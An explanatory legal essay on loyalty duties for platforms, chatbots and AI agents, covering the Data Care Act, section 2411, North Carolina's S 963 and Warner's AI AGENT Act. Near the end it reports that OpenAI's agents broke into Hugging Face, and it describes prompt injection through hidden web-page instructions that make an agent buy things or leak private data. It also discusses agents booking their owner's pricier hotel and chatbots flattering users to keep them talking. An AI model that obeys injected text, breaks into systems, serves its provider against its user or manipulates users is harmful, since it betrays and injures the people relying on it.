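- **Gatekeeping**: security and confidentiality rules for letting outsiders reach users or their data.
- **Influence**: a ban on manipulative design and on taking unreasonable advantage of people who rely on the company.
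- **Mediation**: design rules against harassment and disinformation where users meet each other.

The last of these is very different from a doctor keeping a secret. A platform that fails to control harassment may be careless, but it is not obviously serving itself at the victim's expense unless the harassment helps its business. The general ban is also hard to apply to a company with a hundred million users, because their interests differ. Richards and Hartzog answer that the law should look to the collective best interests of the people who trust the company. This helps with a practice that is bad for nearly everyone, such as the paid detour, but less with a feed that most people enjoy and a minority cannot stop using.

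Richards and Hartzog make a better argument when they criticise both the Data Care Act and Cantwell's bill for requiring users to show harm as well as disloyalty. A duty of care normally requires some injury or risk of injury, but a lawyer who makes money from a client's business secrets has been disloyal even if the client loses nothing.

Some people in industry and Congress fear that a loyalty duty would stifle innovation. Richards and Hartzog reply that it would protect honest firms from competitors that profit by manipulation. They add that if a company can make money only by using data disloyally, "we should celebrate the failure of this business model". Their reply is reasonable from the users' point of view, but they concede that the duty could put some companies out of business.

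### Three federal drafts

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, introduced the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act in December 2019, with Schatz among the co-sponsors. Members of both parties supported the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act in July 2023.

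| Bill | What its loyalty duty covers | Does it forbid self-dealing as such? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (2019) | Deceptive and harmful data practices | No, it requires deception or injury | No vote |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Mainly data minimisation, with limits on sensitive data and on pricing | No | Passed a House committee 53–2, no floor vote |
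| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (2023), section 2411 | Data processing and design that substantially conflict with a person's best interests | Largely, since it requires no separate harm | No vote |

Cantwell's duty depends on what happens to the user. A practice is harmful if it causes, or is likely to cause, financial, physical or reputational injury, or an intrusion on someone's private life that a reasonable person would find offensive. This test is somewhat easier to meet than the Data Care Act's, which requires financial harm to be "material" and an offensive use to be "highly" offensive. The driver on the paid detour could claim a few cents of fuel as financial injury, and could perhaps call the hidden payment deceptive. But a company that profited from a betrayal without deceiving or injuring anyone would not violate the duty.

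The 2022 bill has a title called "Duty of Loyalty", whose first section is a rule on data minimisation. A company may collect, use or pass on data only as far as is "reasonably necessary, proportionate, and limited to" providing what the user asked for, or serving another purpose that the bill permits. This rule might indirectly prevent some disloyal uses. A map app needs a driver's location to plan a route, but not to serve a restaurant's interests. However, an app could collect very little data and still use it against the driver. Richards and Hartzog said that minimisation was only one part of loyalty and that the bill lacked a general rule requiring loyalty.

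They found the opposite mistake in the Kids Online Safety Act, another Senate bill of 2022. It required platforms to act in the best interests of minors, which is the core of a loyalty duty, but called this a duty of care. Counting the bills that contain the word "loyalty" is therefore a poor way to measure the idea's influence.

Section 2411 of the 2023 bill comes closest to what Richards and Hartzog had proposed. It bars a company from processing personal data or designing technology in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person". The conflict must concern either the person's experience of a platform that the company controls or the person's data. The wording is so close to theirs that coincidence seems unlikely, though the resemblance alone does not prove who supplied it.

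The driver would not have to show any injury under section 2411. The dispute would be over whether three minutes is a "substantial" conflict. The protection for data also extends to "a person", not just to a user, so it might cover someone whose phone number a company copied from a friend's address book. The Data Care Act does not protect that person.

### A guide for legislators

Harold Feld, a senior vice president at Public Knowledge, thinks legislation is the right use for Balkin's idea. Balkin had suggested that courts could recognise information fiduciaries through case law, without waiting for a legislature. In *Privacy Legislation, not Common Law Duties*, Feld argues that duties created this way would protect too little. Fiduciary relationships are exceptional, and even if Google and Facebook qualify, a thermostat, a connected toy, a cable operator or a data broker probably does not.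 California's Consumer Privacy Act could regulate all of these, while no court had yet found anyone to be an information fiduciary.

Feld also doubts that the fiduciary route has a special advantage under the First Amendment. States write professional ethics codes into statutes, and he sees no sign that courts treat those rules differently from duties that judges developed. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld rules on how telephone companies use customer information. Feld concludes that a legislature can defend an ordinary privacy law if it builds a good record of the interests at stake, such as protecting consumers or promoting competition.

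Feld nevertheless considers the fiduciary model a better guide for drafting bills than the alternatives. Notice and consent has not protected people well, and treating data as property encourages schemes to pay people for their data. Fiduciary duties can outlast a single transaction, and in some cases the client cannot waive them. Feld wants legislators to borrow these features and go beyond the traditional fiduciary limits where necessary.

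The bills have mostly followed that course, though their drafters may not have read Feld. His view also helps explain New York's decision to include data brokers, which is hard to justify on Balkin's theory. A state would have to defend such a law on ordinary First Amendment grounds, however. Feld is fairly confident that it could, but the Supreme Court's strict treatment of a marketing restriction in *Sorrell* is a reason for less confidence.

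India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses the word "fiduciary" but leaves out most of the duty Balkin attached to it. The act defines a "data fiduciary" as anyone who determines the purpose and means of processing personal data, which is roughly what other privacy laws call a controller. The term comes from an expert committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge. In its 2018 report, the committee explained that people share data in the expectation of trust, and it cited Balkin's article on the First Amendment. The 2023 act requires data fiduciaries to keep data secure, report breaches and have consent or another listed ground for using it, but it imposes no general duty of loyalty. The closest provision bans processing that is likely to harm a child's well-being.

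### Hartzog's advice on language models

On 12 September 2023, Hartzog testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later asked Hartzog in writing how to stop companies that develop large language models from exploiting users' data. Hartzog replied on 13 October in a letter from the Cordell Institute (2023), a policy institute at Washington University. Richards and their colleague Ryan Durrie also signed the letter.

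The letter described language models as "hungry" for data, "leaky" in holding it, "sneaky" in how they gather and use it and "exclusory" in their effects on consumers. It advised against relying on transparency and consent, and recommended duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that would grow stronger as people became more exposed to the models. It cited Balkin's 2020 essay in a footnote on how such duties vary with people's vulnerability. It called section 2411 "the best starting point" for the wording of a statute.

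The letter also made a practical argument for a duty of loyalty. Federal courts often dismiss privacy suits because the plaintiff cannot show a concrete injury, and the Cordell Institute argued that exploiting a relationship of trust can itself be such an injury. This is plausible, since the Supreme Court looks for harms similar to those American courts have traditionally recognised, and betrayal by a fiduciary is one of them. It is harder to predict whether judges would treat betrayal by a chatbot company the same way, under a duty that Congress had only just created.

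Section 2411 suits language models better than a rule about data alone would, because it also covers design. A company could breach it by building a chatbot that flatters people into talking for longer, even if it never sold what they typed. People whose writing a company collected from the web to train its model are in a weaker position, because they may never have used the chatbot and have no relationship of trust with its maker. They would have to rely on the section's protection for the personal data of "a person". The letter recommended the two-step here as well, but it did not draft specific rules for language models. Its examples came from health care, such as tighter limits on using health data for marketing than for medical research.

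## What would loyalty duties require of AI chatbots and agents?

On 25 March 2025, Republican state senator Jim Burgin of North Carolina filed S 624, which would place a duty of loyalty on companies that run chatbots. He later filed much the same bill as S 963, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), which went to the Senate's rules committee on 4 May 2026. Democratic senator Sydney Batch proposed a chatbot loyalty duty with the same definitions in *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), an amendment to a bill on children's use of social media. The Senate tabled the amendment, setting it aside without adopting it.

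### Loyalty to "trusting parties"

S 963 would forbid companies from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". A trusting party is any user who gives the company personal information, voluntarily or not, or who enters into any "information relationship" with it, whether or not they trust it. The bill covers companies with more than $100,000 in annual revenue or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States, so it would reach quite small firms.

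The bill has Richards and Hartzog's two-step structure, a general ban followed by specific rules. Four of its seven specific duties, on collection, personalisation, gatekeeping and influence, match areas on their list. The drafters left out mediation, which makes sense because chatbot users do not usually meet each other. They added duties on emergencies, emotional dependence and disclosure. The overlap is strong evidence that the drafters used Richards and Hartzog's work, though this inference rests on wording alone.

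The emergency duty applies when a user indicates that they intend to harm themselves or someone else. The company must have "reasonably effective systems" to detect this, respond, report it and reduce the danger, and must put users' safety ahead of its other interests. The clause does not specify who should receive the report. This is a serious omission in a duty derived from professional secrecy, because a person who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may not want the police to know. The clause also does not specify what the company owes a stranger whom the user threatens.

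The duty on emotional dependence is probably the best loyalty rule in the bill, because it addresses an actual conflict of interest. A company may earn more if a lonely user keeps talking, but the duty requires it to detect and prevent dependence and to put the user's psychological well-being ahead of "user engagement or retention". The duty is meant for companion chatbots, but it also covers any chatbot designed for extended conversation that mimics human interaction, which includes most general-purpose chatbots. To detect dependence, a company would have to follow someone's intimate conversations over time, but another section requires it to de-identify those conversations before storing or analysing them. The bill accepts pseudonyms as a form of de-identification, so a company could perhaps meet both requirements.

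Under the bill, the company must tell users that the chatbot is not human or sentient and cannot feel emotions "such as love or lust". Users must click to confirm that they understand, and must do so again at the start of every new interaction. A terms-of-service agreement will also establish the duties between company and user. Both provisions rely on the click-through consent that Balkin wanted to move away from. However, a court would probably treat the agreement as an additional requirement, because the general ban does not depend on it.

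The influence duty bars designs that steer users toward results against their best interests, even if the designs injure nobody. A chatbot that talked someone out of cancelling a subscription they no longer used might well breach it. This duty also seems the most likely to face a First Amendment challenge, because it governs what a chatbot tells people. Balkin's comparison with lawyers would answer that challenge only if a court agreed that a chatbot company resembles a lawyer.

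The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the 2025 bill. In *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, it called the language of such duties "vague and undefined by existing case law" and warned that companies might overcorrect to avoid liability, making companion chatbots harder to use for minors or even for everyone. It preferred narrower measures, such as clear disclosures and limits on virtual rewards that keep people online.

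ITIF's criticism is fair for the duties on influence and personalisation, which mostly repeat the general ban, but weaker for the emergency and disclosure rules, which are fairly concrete. The remedies make overcorrection more plausible. According to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025), an injured user could sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. A company facing that risk might find it cheaper to make its chatbot colder or turn vulnerable people away than to work out what loyalty to them requires.

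Other proposals do not impose a duty of loyalty. New Jersey's A5607 uses product liability, which lets an injured person recover damages from the maker of a defective product. Others would rely on a duty of care. Courts have far more experience with both, and both suit the worst cases, such as a chatbot that encourages a suicide. They are less useful against a chatbot that works as designed and injures nobody but steers users toward whatever earns the company the most.

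### Warner's AI AGENT Act

An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can spend the user's money. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill on such agents on 29 June 2026. He introduced it without co-sponsors on 21 July as S. 5051, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It went to the Commerce Committee and faces the same January 2027 deadline as the Data Care Act. On the day Warner introduced it, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner cited the incident when he presented the bill.

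Half of the bill is about competition. It would require any online platform with more than 50 million American customers to let users appoint a "custodial user agent" (software authorised to act for them on the platform) and to give that agent access on fair terms. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, uses Amazon as an example in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). A customer could use her own agent on Amazon, and if she used Amazon's Alexa instead, the company would have to ensure that it served her interests.

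Before an agent could use a platform's interface, its provider would have to register with the FTC. Under the U.S. Senate's June draft, the FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent could apparently operate for about six months with only its provider's attestation. Certification would create a presumption that the provider complied with its duties. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but all of its revenue could come from fees paid by the industry it certified. The draft also counts someone who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register.

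Section 3(g) of the draft sets out the duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the introduced bill describes much the same ones. The agent must protect the user's data, use it only as far as the delegated task reasonably requires, and never sell it or use it for advertising or profiling. It must act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" and keep real-time records of its actions for the user. It may hand its authority to another agent only if the user specifically permits it and the other agent is subject to the same duties. This rule extends Balkin's idea that obligations "run with the data" to the power to act.

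The loyalty clause forbids an agent to manage the user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Any one of these breaches the clause, whereas a breach of the Data Care Act's loyalty duty requires both self-dealing and a further harm or offence.

Users cannot waive these duties by contract "or by any form of user consent". This protects people from terms of service they haven't read, but combined with the ban on foreseeable harm, it may also prevent an agent from doing what its user asks. If a user tells an agent to put their savings into a volatile cryptocurrency, a loss is foreseeable, so the agent arguably must not make the trade. A court might decide that a risk someone knowingly chooses is not a harm. Until then, the safest course for the provider would be to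 have its agent refuse.

### Where the wording came from

Warner first proposed the loyalty clause in the U.S. Senate's *ACCESS Act of 2019* (2019), co-sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would have let people appoint an outside service to manage their accounts on large social networks. Its three loyalty tests and its requirement to register with the FTC are almost identical to the 2026 versions. Warner and four colleagues repeated the language in the U.S. Senate's *ACCESS Act of 2023* (2023). The standard of prudence, the records requirement and the ban on waiver are new in 2026.

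The 2019 clause, in turn, looks like a reworking of the loyalty clause that Schatz had introduced ten months earlier.

| Bill | Self-dealing | Harm | Expectations | What makes conduct unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Care Act (2018) | Benefits the provider to the user's detriment | "Material" physical or financial harm | "Unexpected and highly offensive" | Self-dealing plus one of the other two |
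| ACCESS Act (2019) | Benefits the agent, "an entity", to the user's detriment | "Any reasonably foreseeable harm" | Against the user's directions or reasonable expectations | Any one of the three |
| AI AGENT Act (June 2026 draft) | Benefits the agent, which is software, to the user's detriment | "Any reasonably foreseeable harm" | Against the user's directions or reasonable expectations | Any one of the three |

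Goodman traces the agents' duty of loyalty to Balkin and Zittrain's proposal for information fiduciaries, but Warner's own publications do not make that connection. The June release, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), credits only the ACCESS Act, which it says "anticipated the rise of consumer agents". *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) requires agents to act with "a duty of loyalty to their user" and in a "fiduciary-like manner", but names neither professor. The evidence for a link to Balkin is therefore Goodman's reading and the duty's resemblance to Schatz's clause.

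Reusing the 2019 language may also have introduced an error. In the ACCESS Act, the agent was "an entity", such as a company, which can profit at a user's expense. The 2026 draft redefines the agent as software and calls the company behind it the "custodial user agent provider". But the self-dealing test still refers only to conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent". Software cannot profit, so on a literal reading the test would not cover any conduct.

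A court would probably avoid that reading, because it would make the test pointless. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* supports the same conclusion. It suggests that agents could earn money from affiliate links (commissions on sales) as long as an agent has not "subordinated a consumer's interests to its own", and the provider would collect those commissions. Still, a company facing large penalties would make the literal argument, and adding "or its provider" would rule it out.

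The draft places the loyalty duty on the software, and requires the provider to take "reasonable measures" to ensure that its agents comply. Violations count as the provider's own only if they form "a pattern or practice", so if a provider has taken reasonable measures and its agent commits a single disloyal act, it is unclear whether anyone is legally responsible. Elsewhere, the draft directs the FTC to write rules for deregistering a provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, apparently even once, though Warner's office describes this as a power over repeat violators. Balkin's 2017 lecture avoided this uncertainty about responsibility by placing the duties on the people and businesses that use the machine.

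### An agent that books the wrong hotel

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI gives the example of an AI travel agent that books a more expensive hotel affiliated with the company behind the agent. In an August 2026 policy brief, the institute proposes obligations for companies that develop and deploy agents, based on agency law, which governs people who act for others.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a hotel room near a conference for under $250. The agent finds two comparable hotels on a booking site, one for $200 and one for $240, and books the $240 one because the parent company of the agent's provider owns that hotel.

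If the introduced text of S. 5051 keeps the draft's wording, the $40 is a foreseeable financial harm, and the bill does not require harm to be "material". The booking also goes against what the user reasonably expects, since few people would knowingly pay extra for nothing. Disclosing in the terms of service that the agent favours affiliated hotels should not help the provider, because the draft disregards terms inconsistent with the duties. This makes the draft much stronger than the Data Care Act, under which disclosure could help the company. The self-dealing test should also cover the booking if "agent" includes the company. But if the agent worked only with booking sites that had fewer than 50 million customers, none of these duties would apply.

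The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so a provider that took small sums from many people could face a large penalty. If it knowingly did this to 1,000 people who lost $40,000 in total, the maximum penalty at the current rate would be $53,088,000.

Agency law would lead to a similar result. Goodman cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who describes an agent's duty to act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship. (The principal is the person the agent acts for.) A human travel agent who secretly favoured a relative's hotel would breach that duty, but could book the hotel if the client agreed after hearing all the relevant facts. S. 5051's ban on waiver looks stricter, but an AI agent that showed the user both hotels, disclosed the affiliation and followed the user's choice should satisfy either standard.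 The Stanford brief places the obligations on developers and deployers, which avoids arguments over whether software can benefit from anything.

The example is easy because the hotels are comparable. If the $240 hotel were quieter, and the user had once complained about noise, booking it might be good service. Goodman points out that shoppers weigh price and quality against status, ethics and taste, and that an agent may have to infer how a user weighs them. If it infers wrongly, its choice could look just like favouritism. The agent's records may not show which it was, because the draft requires a record of its actions but not its reasons. Goodman adds that reliable explanations of why an agent acted are not yet available, and that tracing responsibility is even harder when several agents interact.

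These objections are strong against judging a single booking but weaker against investigating thousands. An agent that honestly misjudges what its users want should err towards rival hotels as well as its owner's, while one that serves its owner will mostly err towards the owner's hotels. The FTC could look for that pattern without knowing why the agent made any particular choice, although a provider could hide a small bias among real differences in quality.

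Enforcement would depend on the FTC's willingness to investigate. Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. She thinks Warner's draft bill, especially its registration requirement, may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. An administration could delay the registration of a company it disliked, or ignore violations by one it favoured. This is a more serious concern than under the Data Care Act, because Warner's draft gives neither users nor state attorneys general a right to sue under it. States could still enforce their own laws, except where those laws were inconsistent with the bill.

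### Honest mistakes

Davis Wright Tremaine gives an example that involves no disloyalty. A user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York", and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected. The bill does not settle whether the user, the hotel, the booking site or the provider should bear the loss, or when an agent's purchase legally binds the user.

The booking may still be a violation, because the test of reasonable expectations does not depend on the agent's intentions. That seems harsh on a provider whose product is usually reliable, though the "pattern or practice" rule softens it. But the rule does not help the user, who may have a large hotel charge and no right under the bill to recover the money.

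A seller can also make an agent act against its user's interests by hiding instructions in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions might trick the agent into buying something or revealing private information, and the provider gains nothing. The duty of prudence fits this case better than the duty of loyalty, because the provider's fault, if any, is weak security. The draft contains no specific rule against sellers who manipulate agents, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects that persuasion will be hard to distinguish from interference.

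The draft refers harm from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake" to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals to protect businesses and the government. The group's instructions do not mention users.
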